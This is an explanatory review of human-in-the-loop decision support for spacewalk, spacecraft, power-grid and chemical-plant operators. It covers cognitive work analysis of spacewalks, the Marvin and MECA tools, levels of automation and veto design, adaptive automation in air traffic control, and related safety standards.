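# Human-in-the-loop decision support for operators in spaceflight, spacewalks and critical infrastructure

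## What operators do and what decision support is

Operators are the people who monitor and control a running system, such as a spacecraft, a power grid or a chemical plant. Many of them use a decision support system, which is software that gathers or interprets information or recommends actions, but leaves the decision to a person. On a future Mars spacewalk, for example, two astronauts would work outside in suits while a third, the intravehicular (IV) crew member, stayed inside and tracked their remaining oxygen and their progress through the schedule. If one of them fell behind on a repair, the IV crew member would have to work out whether the oxygen would last for the rest of the plan and the walk back. Mission control, the ground team that directs or advises the crew, could not help in time, because radio messages between Mars and Earth take between 4 and 20 minutes each way. *Addressing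 the envisioned world problem* (Miller and Feigh, 2019) describes a laboratory simulation of such a spacewalk, with two stand-in astronauts and a volunteer at the IV workstation, built to test software for the IV crew member.

Anyone who pays for decision support software needs to know whether it reduces error and improves operators' awareness. They also need to know which operators it helps, because those in spacecraft, on spacewalks and in control rooms work under quite different conditions.

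### Three settings

Ground controllers do most of the work of operating the International Space Station. According to NASA, mission control in Houston has near-full command of the vehicle. In *Information Systems for Crew-Led Operations Beyond Low-Earth Orbit*, McTigue, Panontin and colleagues trace this arrangement back through the Space Shuttle to Apollo. Specialists on Earth watch live telemetry, the measurements a spacecraft sends down, and have the expertise and computing power to interpret it. Much of this work is routine. In NASA's podcast episode *Mission Control* (2025), four flight controllers talk about writing the astronauts' daily schedules, tracking equipment and managing the station's electricity and internet. Emergencies are rare. NASA counted 33 vehicle faults between 2001 and 2019 that were unanticipated, had no known origin and needed urgent diagnosis, or about 1.7 a year.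 When something does go wrong, frequent supply ships can bring spare parts, and the crew can be back on Earth within hours.

A spacewalk, or extravehicular activity (EVA), is any suited work outside a spacecraft, in orbit or on a planetary surface. *Working in Space* (Feigh, Miller and Pittman, 2018) describes the team that supports a station spacewalk. Controllers at three main consoles cover systems, tasks and the airlock, and dozens more support them from back rooms. Their messages reach the crew through one controller, the Ground IV, who is one of only two people allowed to speak to the astronauts directly. Miller and Feigh report that 28% of spacewalks up to July 2016 had significant incidents that specialists on Earth had to step in immediately to fix.

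Mission control is less able to help crews who are farther away. *Review of Advanced Informatics and Display Systems for Extravehicular Activity Operations*, by Elston, Keller and colleagues, reports that the one-way communication delay averaged about 1.25 seconds in Apollo but will be 5 to 14 seconds, with intermittent blackouts, at the lunar south pole, where NASA's Artemis programme plans to send astronauts. It adds that Artemis will put a dedicated intravehicular (IV) crew member on board to take over some of mission control's present work. For *Identifying cognitive capabilities required for optimal surface extravehicular activity performance*, Anderson, Jorge and Bell (2025) interviewed 15 astronauts and spacewalk experts, whose answers suggested that preparing for a spacewalk is more mentally demanding for the IV crew member than for the people going outside. This is expert judgement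 rather than measured performance, though the four astronauts in the group had more than 71 hours of spacewalking between them.

Control-room operators see most of what they control only through instruments. A grid operator watches voltages, line loadings and frequency across a region, and can switch lines, call on generators or, at worst, cut off customers. A process-plant operator watches temperatures, pressures, flows and tank levels, and works valves and pumps. Both run cyber-physical infrastructure, meaning physical plant that people operate through computers and networks. A wrong reading on a screen can look exactly like a right one. The blackout that hit the north-eastern United States and Ontario on 14 August 2003 is the standard example of what can follow. *System Personnel Training Reliability Standards* (2010) quotes the official inquiry's finding that poor training for emergencies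 contributed to the operators' lack of awareness and to their failure to declare an emergency before events began moving too fast for people to control.

In all three settings, the process determines how long operators have to decide. Oxygen runs down while a crew deliberates, and an overloaded line will trip if the operator takes too long. Operators have only partial information, because it arrives by radio or through sensors that may have failed. They also often cannot reverse an action. A plant cannot recover gas it has vented, and a crew that abandons a sampling site on Mars may never return to it.

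The settings differ most in latency, the delay before a message arrives. A control-room operator gets readings almost at once and can telephone an engineer. Space station crews are in nearly the same position, but a crew on Mars would have to handle anything urgent alone. As the delay grows, fewer people are available to do the work. NASA modelled a nine-month transit to Mars in which the crew takes over tasks from the ground, and predicted that the ship would need more than six people to match the work hours of a four-person station mission. The model assumed tasks like those on the station, so the number is a rough guide.

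Training differs too. In one career path that NASA lays out, a flight controller typically needs 18 months to earn a first certification. Astronauts spend an average of 300 hours in simulators before launch, by NASA's count, which is about seven and a half working weeks for all of a vehicle's systems. They have other training as well, so the comparison is loose. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets the standards for the North American grid. Its *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires certified operators in real-time control posts, and its *Operations Personnel Training* requires each company to base its training on a list of its own real-time tasks. An astronaut who takes over a flight controller's job will probably know less about it than the controller did, and will have nobody to ask. Software that puts the data in order can serve a specialist in Houston well,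 but that astronaut may also need it to explain what the data mean.

### What counts as decision support

Decision support software gives different amounts of help depending on whether it gathers information, interprets it or recommends an action. During a spacewalk, it gathers when it puts each spacewalker's oxygen reading next to the schedule, interprets when it calculates how many minutes of margin remain, and recommends when it proposes which task to drop. A medical system for long missions could do all three. *The value of a spaceflight clinical decision support system* lists functions that hospital software already performs, including tracking drug stocks, warning of dangerous prescriptions and suggesting diagnoses and treatments, though the clinician still decides what to give the patient.

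Marvin, the tool that Feigh and colleagues developed for the IV crew member, mostly gathers and interprets information. The operator marks each step as the spacewalkers finish it, and the software recalculates their progress and spare time and shows both next to their life support readings. With paper timelines, the operator has to do that arithmetic mentally while talking to the crew. The operator still decides what to do if spare time is running out.

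Alarms, written procedures and autopilots also help operators, and it is easy to confuse them with decision support:

- An alarm reports that a value has crossed a limit. A high-level alarm on a chemical tank sounds when the liquid passes a set height, and the operator must then find out why and choose a response.
- A written procedure gives steps that somebody worked out beforehand. NASA uses the word for the step-by-step instructions of a spacewalk. A procedure tells the crew what to do in the situation its writers had in mind, and it cannot check whether the crew is in that situation.
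- An autopilot acts. An aircraft's autopilot holds an altitude by moving the control surfaces itself. The pilot chooses the altitude and can disconnect the system, but does not approve each correction.

Decision support differs from an autopilot in who decides. Researchers rank the many arrangements between the two as levels of automation. In the strict sense, a human is in the loop when an action needs a person's decision before it takes effect.

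Real products combine these functions. Marvin's display stays quiet until it has an alert to show, as an alarm does. Maestro, which has supported station spacewalks since November 2022, began with procedures, which flight controllers use it to write and edit. Elston and colleagues explain that it also compares expected with actual progress and lets the team rearrange steps into a new timeline during the spacewalk. Those functions are decision support. The categories therefore describe what software does at a given moment better than they describe whole products, so a finding about Marvin's timeline calculations might not hold for its alerts.

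### The joint cognitive system

In the early 1980s the psychologists Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed cognitive systems engineering, the field of designing people and machines together, as one system that does mental work. They were responding to control-room accidents, above all the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where trained operators misunderstood what was happening inside the reactor. *Cognitive systems engineering* (Hollnagel and Woods, 1999), a reprint of their founding 1983 paper, contrasts the approach with earlier research on people and machines, which had worked mainly at the physical and physiological level. Research at that level can establish whether an operator can reach a switch or read a dial, but it is much less useful for explaining why an operator who can see every dial draws the wrong conclusion.

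*Engineering Cognitive Systems* (2017) points out that Hollnagel and Woods used "cognitive systems engineering" to mean the engineering of cognitive systems. The name has caused some confusion because it can also be read as systems engineering from a cognitive point of view. Woods's 1985 article *Cognitive Technologies* defines a cognitive system as one that pursues goals and uses knowledge about itself and its environment to monitor, plan and modify its actions. People fit that description, and Woods accepts that some software does too. The field's central claim is that a person and a machine working on the same problem also form a joint cognitive system, and that designers should build and judge the pair as a unit.

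Software can perform differently alone than when paired with an operator. Suppose, using invented numbers, that software diagnoses faults correctly in 90 cases out of 100. An operator who accepts every diagnosis will be right 90 times. If the operator instead checks each one, and corrects 5 of the 10 wrong diagnoses but also rejects 10 of the 90 correct ones and acts wrongly as a result, the pair is right 85 times, which is worse than the software alone. If the operator were better at spotting errors, the pair could be right more than 90 times. Woods cites mathematical models of a machine monitor followed by a human one, in which the pair can also do considerably better or worse than the machine, depending mainly on how readily the machine raises an alert and on the person's monitoring strategy and workload. The models describe the person's part using sensitivity, which is how well the person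 tells right machine answers from wrong ones, and the response criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before accepting or rejecting an answer.

Woods criticized an approach to design common in the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that encoded a specialist's knowledge as rules. Designers first built a machine that usually gave correct answers, and only then considered the user, who fed it data and accepted or overrode the result. Woods called the user's position a responsibility-authority double bind. The user is responsible for the outcome but in practice can only accept or override the machine's answer, and will stop overriding it if the consequences of being wrong are too severe. The user may also lose the skill needed to spot a bad answer. Woods quotes a complaint about chip-design software that does the whole layout but leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer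 who has to finish the job does not know why the program placed anything where it did, and must rethink the problem from the beginning.

Woods argues that good advice helps the operator frame the problem and test a plan, for instance by warning of a side effect or a missing precondition. The evidence for this is limited and comes largely from studies of university computer users asking specialists for help. Sessions went poorly when the adviser controlled the conversation and handed over a solution, often to a problem slightly different from the user's real one. Those users had time to talk, but an operator with two minutes left may well prefer a plain recommendation. Only tests on operators under time pressure can show which kind of advice works better for them.

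Such tests have to measure the operator's situation awareness, workload and errors, as well as how often the software is right. Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. Workload is the demand a task places on an operator relative to that operator's capacity. Human error is an action or omission that departs from what the situation required, judged against a stated standard.

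### Starting from the machine or from the work

The older approach, still common, is to design the machine first and train people to fit it. Miller and Feigh call this the technology-driven path. They say the new tool tends to change the job in ways its designers did not foresee, and operators either invent workarounds or refuse to use it. Their examples include an automated air traffic control system that took 14 years and cost $5 billion but never entered service, and electronic checklists that astronauts adopted only to a limited extent. They recommend that designers instead first establish what the future job will demand, then ask how far today's tools would meet those demands, and only then propose new technology.

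The case for this order is reasonable but unproven. Miller and Feigh chose their examples of failure to illustrate the argument, and a project can fail for many reasons besides the order in which its designers worked. Their laboratory study does not settle the question either, because it compared Marvin with a workstation based on paper timelines, and both were designed to meet the same list of requirements. Better results with Marvin are evidence that it improves on the paper-based design, but they don't show whether a team that started from the technology would have built something worse.

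The joint view does not make training or automation redundant either. The inquiry into the 2003 blackout recommended better training, and no display would have removed the need for it. Woods accepts that an automated decision system is a viable answer when the problem is a dangerous environment. He objects to building a diagnostic machine merely because human diagnosis is disappointing, without first asking which part of the diagnosis goes wrong. An operator who fixes on one explanation too early needs help to consider others, and a machine that gives only its own answer could make the fixation worse. Finding the weak point requires studying the job. For Marvin, Miller and Feigh used cognitive work analysis, a method that models the constraints on a job to work out what its tools must provide. They spent most of two years on the modelling before deciding that their software would serve two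 functions, timeline and life support.

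## Working out what an operator needs to know

Cognitive work analysis starts from the limits on a job. Jens Rasmussen and his colleagues at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory developed it in the 1980s, originally for nuclear power. Other ways of studying work record what people do today or set out the steps they ought to follow. Either description can go out of date when the tools change, but limits tend to last longer. For example, spacewalkers cannot use more oxygen than they carry, whether somebody tracks it on paper or by computer.

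The full method has five phases, which cover the system that people control, the tasks of controlling it, the strategies open to them, how they divide the work and the skills they need. Miller and Feigh, working with Kerry McGuire, completed the first two for spacewalks. The team had no experience of spacewalks, so they added a preliminary step of diagramming the people who take part and the information that passes between them. To keep the job manageable, they included only the certified flight controllers who specialise in spacewalks. Drawing the diagram helped them find more experts to interview. It also revealed that, while many people around the programme could describe how the suited astronauts worked and which tools they used, some otherwise knowledgeable people did not realise how much the controllers on the ground influenced a spacewalk.

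Each expert they interviewed led them to others. They also watched recordings of station, Shuttle and Apollo spacewalks and of training runs, which taught them the controllers' vocabulary and made later interviews more productive.

### From purposes down to hardware

The first model, the abstraction hierarchy, describes a system at five levels, from its purposes down to its physical parts. *Preliminary Work Domain Analysis for Human Extravehicular Activity* contains an early version for spacewalks. It draws on NASA's console handbooks, interviews with four experts and about 26 hours of footage from four spacewalks, two of which departed from the plan.

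| Level | What it describes | On a spacewalk |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Why the work exists | Achieving the objectives while keeping the crew and vehicle safe |
| Abstract function | What everyone has to keep in balance | Mass, energy and resources |
| Generalized function | The processes that keep the balance | Monitoring life support, tracking the timeline, responding to anomalies |
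| Physical function | What the people and equipment can do | The capacity of the suit's life support, the crew's endurance |
| Physical form | Where things are and what condition they are in | The location and condition of the suit, the spacecraft and the worksite |

Moving up the levels explains why something is there, and moving down explains how it is achieved. An oxygen tank, for example, is part of the suit's physical form. It lets the suit supply breathable gas. Somebody has to monitor that gas so that the crew stay within their resources, which keeps them alive. An analyst can follow the same links from a broken part to the purpose it threatens.

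Miller and Feigh took the most care with the top three levels because these do not depend on today's equipment. A Mars suit may store oxygen differently, but someone will still have to monitor the oxygen. They drew a separate hierarchy for the environment, including features such as terrain and radiation, and gave it no top level because nature has no purpose.

The early version covers the spacewalk but not the preparation for it, which experts interviewed by Anderson and colleagues considered especially demanding for the IV crew member. Its builders completed only six of the nine steps in their procedure because they lacked time and resources. They also left out social constraints, which matter a good deal for Mars, where the crew would have to make decisions that Houston makes now.

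### Choosing the functions and the user

A hierarchy lists far more functions than one piece of software can support. To narrow them down, the analyst draws a grid called a contextual activity template, with the functions down one side and the phases of the operation across the top. The analyst then marks the phases in which each function is active. A grid for a spacewalk might have columns for leaving the airlock, working at a site and coming back in. Handling tools would matter mainly while working at the site, and monitoring life support would matter in every phase.

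Managing the timeline and managing life support stood out in the grid because flight controllers worked on them throughout a spacewalk. Miller and Feigh also chose these two functions because NASA organises its spacewalk controllers around them, and because the experts considered both whenever they dealt with anything else. The functions also depend on each other, so an operator who follows only the schedule or only the oxygen can approve a plan that the crew cannot safely finish.

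They chose the IV crew member as the user because latency means that someone with the crew will have to do at least part of the flight controllers' work. The IV crew member can monitor the suits from inside the spacecraft and use its link to Earth. NASA's Desert RATS field tests, in which crews rehearsed planetary exploration on Earth, give some support to this choice. Elston and colleagues report that having at least one person inside during these tests was important for keeping the team aware of the situation.

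### What an expert knows between noticing and acting

The decision ladder sets out the steps between noticing that something needs attention and acting on it. An operator notices an alert, gathers observations, works out the system's state, weighs the options against the goals, chooses a target, and plans and carries out a response. Experts often skip steps. For example, a controller who recognises a familiar fault may go straight from the observations to the procedure. The ladder separates activities, such as looking up a value, from the resulting states of knowledge, such as knowing that the value is too low.

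Miller and Feigh kept the states of knowledge and wrote each one as a question. They left out the activities because the way a controller finds something out depends on the tools on the console. They drafted the questions from what they had seen controllers do, for one ladder whose goal was timeline management and another whose goal was life support management. They then went through the questions one at a time with experts, who said whether each was correct and whether any were missing.

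Each question then produced at least one pair of requirements. A cognitive work requirement specifies a demand, task or decision the operator needs support with. An information relationship requirement specifies the context that turns raw data into information the operator can use. Other researchers devised both types in the early 2000s so that engineers could handle an operator's mental work the same way they handle a limit on weight or power.

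As an invented example, the question "How far behind the plan is the crew?" would convert into two requirements. The cognitive work requirement is that the IV crew member must be able to judge the crew's progress against the plan. The information relationship requirement is that the tool must relate the time elapsed to the time planned for the steps completed so far. A clock reading of 2 hours 35 minutes is only data until the operator can see that the crew was due to finish this step at 2 hours 10 minutes and is therefore 25 minutes late.

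Neither requirement specifies software. A paper timeline and a pencil could meet both, though the operator would have to do the subtraction, so one set of requirements could serve both Marvin and the paper-based workstation.

Earlier projects had derived such requirements from the abstraction hierarchy. Miller and Feigh found the ladder easier to explain to experts and its results easier to track. They then checked their requirements against eight qualities that engineers expect, including being necessary, correct and unambiguous. They thought the requirements did well on six, but left it to later stages of design to determine whether anyone could verify that a tool met them and whether such a tool was feasible to build. It would be hard to judge a finished tool against a requirement that nobody can verify, so at this point the analysis specified well what to build but less well how to test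 it.

### Studying work that does not exist yet

All of this describes spacewalks as NASA runs them now, from the ground and with almost no delay. Nobody has yet supported a spacewalk on Mars from a nearby spacecraft. Designers can study only present-day work, but the new tool and setting will change that work, including what counts as expertise and how things go wrong. David Woods and Sidney Dekker called this the envisioned world problem. They warned that people imagine the same future in different ways and leave much of it vague. Plans can also lose touch with research on how such changes affect people's work, and advocates of a new system tend to be too confident that it will have only the effects they predict.

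Miller and Feigh approached the future job in three stages and used the requirements to connect them. In the first stage, they studied present-day spacewalks. In the second, they joined analogue missions, which are simulated space missions on Earth. NASA was already running three suitable programmes: the Pavilion Lake Research Project and NEEMO, which both worked underwater, and BASALT, which sent crews across lava fields with communication delays like those between Earth and Mars. Miller and Feigh helped to develop the timelines, supplied simulated life support software, and either took part in the simulated spacewalks or watched in silence. They saw which tools and measures other researchers were using, and confirmed that software for the IV crew member had received little formal study.

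The analogue missions were also biased, because their organisers wanted to learn about field science, which spacewalkers have not done since Apollo. Miller and Feigh therefore used the Apollo records to measure how far the moonwalks had departed from their schedules, so they could build realistic delays and changes into their own scenarios.

The third stage was a simplified laboratory, which the 2019 paper calls "spartan". It lacked most of the realism of a field mission but gave the researchers enough control to present different people with the same events. Miller and Feigh tested only the lowest steps of the two ladders, noticing an alert and gathering observations, and had participants handle the timeline and life support at the same time. The laboratory results therefore provide little evidence about the later steps, such as weighing options and choosing a target.

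They also planned to go back and forth between the laboratory and the analogue missions, using each to correct the other. They did not fully do this in the spacewalk project, and describe it as a challenge for later research.

### Situated cognitive engineering and MECA

*The Mission Execution Crew Assistant*, by Neerincx, Lindenberg and colleagues, describes the design of MECA, a set of personal software assistants for astronauts on the Moon or Mars, which the European Space Agency funded. The team used a method called situated cognitive engineering. They studied the demands of the mission, the relevant psychology and the technology likely to be available before settling the requirements, whereas Miller and Feigh tried to put off ideas about technology until they knew what the work required.

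The two methods also organise their results differently. The MECA team wrote stories about particular events and attached requirements and testable claims to them. In the main story, an astronaut's suit heater fails during a walk on Mars. MECA helps him diagnose the fault, predicts hypothermia and calls for help. The crew send a rover to fetch him while a colleague in the habitat prepares to treat him. One requirement behind this story is that "MECA shall enhance crew capabilities to perceive their environment", including the state of the equipment and the crew's health, in enough detail to guarantee the crew's safety and the mission's success. The team linked this requirement to a written case about treating a hypothermic astronaut, and marked the steps in the story where they expected situation awareness to improve.

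These links make it easy to see what a test should look for. But the requirement itself is too broad for an engineer to tell how much detail is enough. It also assumes that the solution will be a piece of software called MECA, an assumption that none of Miller and Feigh's requirements needed to make.

There were 142 requirements after eight experts from the European Space Agency had reviewed them. Later reviews and trials left 104 unchanged, refined 38 and added 25, for a total of 167. As an independent check, the team also ran a work domain analysis, the first phase of cognitive work analysis. It showed that the requirements covered the technical side of a Mars surface mission well enough but needed more on everyday living. This is modest evidence that the two methods work better together, since an abstraction hierarchy can reveal parts of a job that nobody has thought to write a story about.

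MECA's trials are weaker evidence of whether the resulting tool was any good. Eleven people played the roles in the story in a virtual Mars landscape while a hidden experimenter performed most of the software's functions. Eight found MECA pleasant to work with, and six thought it gave enough support. Neerincx and colleagues conclude that the results confirmed their claims, including the one about situation awareness. That seems too strong, because their figures only count participants' opinions and they report no comparison with people doing the same job without MECA. The trials were more useful for finding faults. Submarine operators, who stood in for astronauts busy with station training, liked the idea but said the software was too rigid and might restrict a crew too much.

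Parts of the approach have spread. Neerincx explains in *Situated Cognitive Engineering for Crew Support in Space* that one group traditionally wrote the procedures for space systems while another designed the displays, so the two often did not match. In his team's process, both groups work from a shared analysis of the task, and a European standard for human factors in space engineering now includes this process. *Expert Tools to Support Crew Autonomous Operations in Complex Human Spacecraft* describes another project, ETECA, that used situated cognitive engineering to set requirements for crew decision support. This adoption shows that engineers find the method usable. However, neither the MECA team nor Miller and Feigh compared their tool with one produced by the other method, so there is no good basis for ranking the two methods.

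### Objections to this kind of analysis

Cognitive work analysis is slow. The modelling took up nearly half of Miller and Feigh's four-year project, partly because they started with no knowledge of spacewalks and had to wait until experts were free. A team that already knew the job might finish sooner.

Anderson and colleagues used a quicker method, cognitive task analysis, in which researchers ask experts directly where a job is mentally difficult. They needed only an hour with each expert and finished the interviews in three months, though they could start from a list of spacewalk tasks that NASA had already drawn up. The interviews show which tasks experts find demanding, why, and what skills the tasks require. The information relationship requirements are meant to give designers a systematic account of which data an operator has to combine, which the interviews do not provide.

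Another option is to let operators build their own tools. Miller, Charney and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Exploration Missions by Enabling Exploration Mission System Software*, recount that James Montalvo, a certified spacewalk flight controller, began work in 2013 on what became Maestro. Dedicated development started in 2019, and the tool entered service three years later. This was not fast either, although the project had few resources for much of that time. Having an operator start the work avoided the risk that researchers would produce a good analysis that no developer used, which Elston and colleagues describe as a common failing in cognitive systems engineering.

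A second worry is that the result depends on who does the analysis and whom they ask. Miller and Feigh acknowledge that they relied on many assumptions and explored only a small part of the possible designs. Their main defence is that experts checked the models and that anyone who disputes a requirement can trace it back to the question it came from. This makes mistakes easier to find, but it would not reveal anything the experts all overlooked, and most of them were flight controllers and their managers.

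Anderson and colleagues' ratings suggest that the results depend on which experts are asked. Astronauts gave the tasks of a surface spacewalk an average mental demand of 47 out of 100, while operations staff, such as flight controllers and instructors, gave them 59. The groups also disagreed about which task was hardest. Astronauts picked identifying rock samples, operations staff picked handling payloads, and researchers picked travelling across the surface, which also had the highest average overall. With only four to six people in each group, these differences could be due to chance. Still, a team that began by asking which task was most demanding might well have built a navigation aid. Miller and Feigh reached a different answer partly because they asked which functions continue throughout the spacewalk. Both questions are sensible, and the method doesn't determine which to ask first.

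For a Mars mission, I think the most serious objection is that studying today's work may carry today's habits into the future. Miller and Feigh reply that they deliberately removed those habits by leaving current tools out of the top levels of the hierarchy and current activities out of the ladders. They also argue that the constraints on present-day spacewalks will usually apply to future ones. Tokadlı (2017), in *Development of Design Requirements for a Cognitive Assistant in Space Missions*, also began with the existing partnership between mission control and the crew, and used a model of their joint decision-making to specify an onboard assistant.

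The reply works well for physical limits such as oxygen but is less convincing about how people share the work. The questions in the ladders come from a large team of specialists, and one IV crew member may not have time to ask them all. NASA has already had trouble moving a tool from one kind of user to another. Elston and colleagues describe how NASA tried to adapt SPIFe, a scheduling program designed for mission planners on the ground, for crews to use during a mission. The attempt failed because the crews needed a mobile tool they could share, and NASA developed a separate one, Playbook.

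Future crews will also face questions that no controller asks today, such as whether advice from Earth still applies when it is 20 minutes old. Interviews about present-day spacewalks are unlikely to reveal these questions, so researchers have to find them through the analogue missions. Miller and colleagues concluded from the spacewalk project that studying existing work can guide technology for future work, as long as designers develop the tool alongside the future job. However, they were judging their own method, and no crew has yet used the resulting tool on another planet.

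## Human in the loop: who decides and what the software may do

An analysis of the work shows what an operator needs to know, but designers still have to decide which decisions the software may make. Developers often promise a "human in the loop", but the phrase covers arrangements that give the operator very different amounts of control. Strictly, an operator is in the loop only if the action has to wait for their decision. An operator is on the loop if the machine acts by default and the operator can stop it. An operator who is merely informed learns what the machine is doing but cannot change it in time.

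These are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the operator does nothing. For example, software may propose closing a valve in a chemical plant. If the valve stays open until the operator confirms, the operator is in the loop. If it closes after a countdown unless the operator cancels, the operator is on the loop. If the software closes it at once and logs the action, the operator is only informed.

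A person's role can depend on the action, and different people can have different roles in the same action. A pilot using an autopilot is in the loop for choosing the altitude but only on the loop for each movement of the control surfaces. On a ship near Mars, software might announce an action and wait ten minutes for an objection. The crew could stop it, but a veto from mission control would arrive 8 to 40 minutes after the announcement because messages have to travel both ways. For most of the mission that would be too late, so the controllers would only be informed.

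### A veto the operator cannot use

A harder case is grid control software that is about to cut power to a district to relieve an overloaded line and gives the operator ten seconds to veto. The screen shows the proposed action but not the readings behind it, which would take a minute to look up. The operator is on the loop, because the action goes ahead unless vetoed, but cannot tell in time whether the action is a good one.

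Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of every 100 proposed actions are wrong. An operator who vetoes one in ten without being able to judge them will, on average, stop 1 of the 10 wrong actions and 9 of the 90 right ones. An operator who never uses the veto lets all 10 wrong actions through.

Requiring approval would put the operator in the loop, but it would not supply the missing readings. An operator who approved everything would let through the same 10 errors, and one who hesitated might lose the line. The definition therefore establishes who has authority over an action, but not whether that person has the information and time to use it well. Designers who cannot provide both can look for a temporary measure, such as a smaller cut in load, that leaves time for a real decision. Otherwise they should treat the action as automatic and test the software as thoroughly as they would if nobody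 were watching it.

### Four stages, and levels within each

Software can shape a decision before anyone approves it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that software can take over into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can set the level of automation separately for each stage, from fully manual to fully automatic.

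The model's later stages use a ten-level scale that Sheridan helped devise in the 1970s. The right-hand column below is based on the definitions above.

| Level | What the software does | Operator's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | In the loop |
| 2–4 | Lists all the options, narrows them to a few, or recommends one | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the operator approves | In the loop |
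| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the operator always, on request, or when its own rules call for it | At most informed |
| 10 | Acts without involving the operator | Neither in nor on the loop |

The ten-second veto is level 6. The US nuclear industry has a shorter scale with five levels: manual operation, shared control, operation by consent, operation by exception and autonomous operation. Operation by consent corresponds roughly to level 5, and operation by exception to level 6.

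The scheme is most useful for tools that do a lot at one stage and nothing at another, such as Marvin, the spacewalk tool, and computer-based procedures in nuclear control rooms. The nuclear systems show written procedures on a screen, and the more capable versions also read the plant's instruments and check whether the conditions for each step are met.

| Stage | Marvin | Computer-based procedures |
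|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Displays life support readings, but the operator marks finished steps by hand | Collect the plant readings that a step calls for |
| Interpreting | Calculates progress and spare time, and raises alerts | Check the readings against the step's conditions |
| Choosing | Leaves the choice to the operator | Point to the next step that the procedure prescribes |
| Carrying out | Leaves the operator to instruct the spacewalkers | Leave the operator to work the controls, though some newer systems carry out steps themselves |

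On a single scale, both tools would rank near the bottom because a person takes the action, but that ranking would hide how much of the interpretation the tools now do. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device independently doing something that a person used to do. By that definition, Marvin's arithmetic is automation too. If the operator marks the wrong step as finished, the spare time on the screen will be wrong, and the operator will still decide what to do next, but with wrong information.

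Parasuraman and colleagues propose that designers judge a level of automation first by its effects on the operator's workload, situation awareness, vigilance in checking and skill, and then by how reliable the software is and how much harm its errors could do. These criteria can conflict, and the model has no formula for calculating the right level from them. For example, a filter that hides minor readings may reduce workload but also hide the early sign of a fault. The model's stages can also overlap. A low-oxygen alert interprets a reading, but whoever set its threshold has already made part of the decision about when to act.

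### Constraints on dangerous advice

When an error could kill someone, designers usually restrict what the software may recommend. For example, a spacewalk planner could be allowed to reorder or drop tasks but not to propose a plan that leaves too little oxygen for the walk back. An interval check places a similar limit on a controller trained on data. These limits prevent only the dangers that someone anticipated, so software can stay within all of them and still give wrong advice, such as telling a crew to repair a part that works.

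Designers can also require confirmation before an action takes effect. A good prompt states the action, the reason for it, the likely result and how long the operator can wait. People who approve dozens of harmless actions an hour may approve a dangerous one out of habit, so it makes sense to require confirmation only for actions that are hard to reverse.

Industrial plants and power grids add protection systems that work separately from both the operator and the advisory software. In a chemical plant, a separate set of sensors and valves can shut down a process when the pressure passes a limit, whatever the software recommends. In an invented example, if bad advice would cause dangerous pressure once in 100 uses and the protection system fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, both will fail together once in 100,000 uses, provided the failures are independent. If both systems read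 the same broken sensor, that single fault can defeat them both.

Wang and Pinto (2023) point out in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* that safety analysis has traditionally treated the operator only as a safeguard against the system's hazards, although people fail too. An operator who sees only the software's summary can't easily catch errors in it.

The software should show uncertainty where it could change the decision. An estimate of "40 minutes of spare time" may call for a different plan than "probably between 10 and 70 minutes", even though both centre on 40. The software should also show how old the data is, especially after a communication blackout. But a range takes longer to read and act on than a single number, so designers need to test these displays on operators who are short of time.

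Finally, the tool has to fail safely. It should show that it has stopped working, withdraw old recommendations and leave the operator with the underlying readings and another way to do the job, such as a paper timeline. The process may have to continue without the tool. Operators can often shut down a chemical reactor, but a crew cannot shut down its life support while investigating a software fault.

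### Changing the division of labour during work

A fixed division of labour between operator and machine may work on a quiet shift but fail on a busy one. Adaptive automation changes the division while people work, usually by giving the machine more to do when the operator is overloaded. The European project CODA (Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant), which is unrelated to NASA's tool of the same name, tried this with air traffic controllers.

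*Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) describes a system that monitors air traffic, the controller's tasks and signs of workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance, which it estimates partly from brain activity. It predicts how these will develop and proposes handing some flights to an AI assistant before the controller is overloaded. At the low level of autonomy, the controller has to approve each transfer. At the high level, the system transfers flights automatically and the controller can take them back, so the controller moves from in the loop to on the loop. These levels cover only the transfer, and agreeing to hand over a flight is different from approving each decision the assistant then makes about it.

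Four controllers tested the prototype in Madrid in March 2025. They handled realistic simulated traffic that built up gradually, eased off or came in sudden peaks. Bonelli reports better situation awareness and vigilance, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts between aircraft at peak times. Mental workload did not change significantly. Bonelli attributes this to the time needed to learn the system and the need to keep monitoring flights the AI had taken over.

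The workload result matters most, because the project aimed to address workload peaks. Delegating a flight removes one task but adds the task of monitoring the delegate. The favourable results are only a first indication, since four people are too few to represent controllers in general and Bonelli reports the direction of the changes but not their size. Predictions of workload and fatigue matched expectations reasonably well, but those of stress and vigilance were less accurate. If the system misjudges an operator's state, it could take work away from someone who is coping or fail to relieve someone who needs help.

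*Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026) found no publicly documented and validated manufacturing system that combined live monitoring of workers, changes to their tasks and feedback from them. The review covered published research, so it may have missed private systems.

### What the rules require

NASA (2026) approved the latest revision of the human factors volume of its spaceflight human-system standard in July. The standard consists of "shall" statements and applies to all NASA spaceflight programmes, so it binds the people who build a lander or a spacesuit. Each programme uses it to write more specific requirements for its own systems, and these set the details for a particular tool.

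The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews the design of the screens and controls that connect operators with a plant. Its staff judge them against the *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, following a procedure set out in a companion document. The guidelines cover alarms, automation, computer-based procedures and their backups, and operation by consent and by exception, among other topics. They are criteria for reviewers rather than laws, and they do not require the same level of automation for every function. The NRC has separately examined whether its guidance is complete enough for reviewing adaptive automation.

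Process plants also have two closely related alarm-management standards, ISA-18.2 in the United States and IEC 62682 internationally. Both reserve the word "alarm" for a signal that needs a timely response from the operator. They require the company to justify each alarm, record how the operator should respond, and monitor the alarm system's overall performance. A common threshold for an alarm flood is more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. Advisory software that issues its own warnings can push an operator over that threshold even if every warning is correct.

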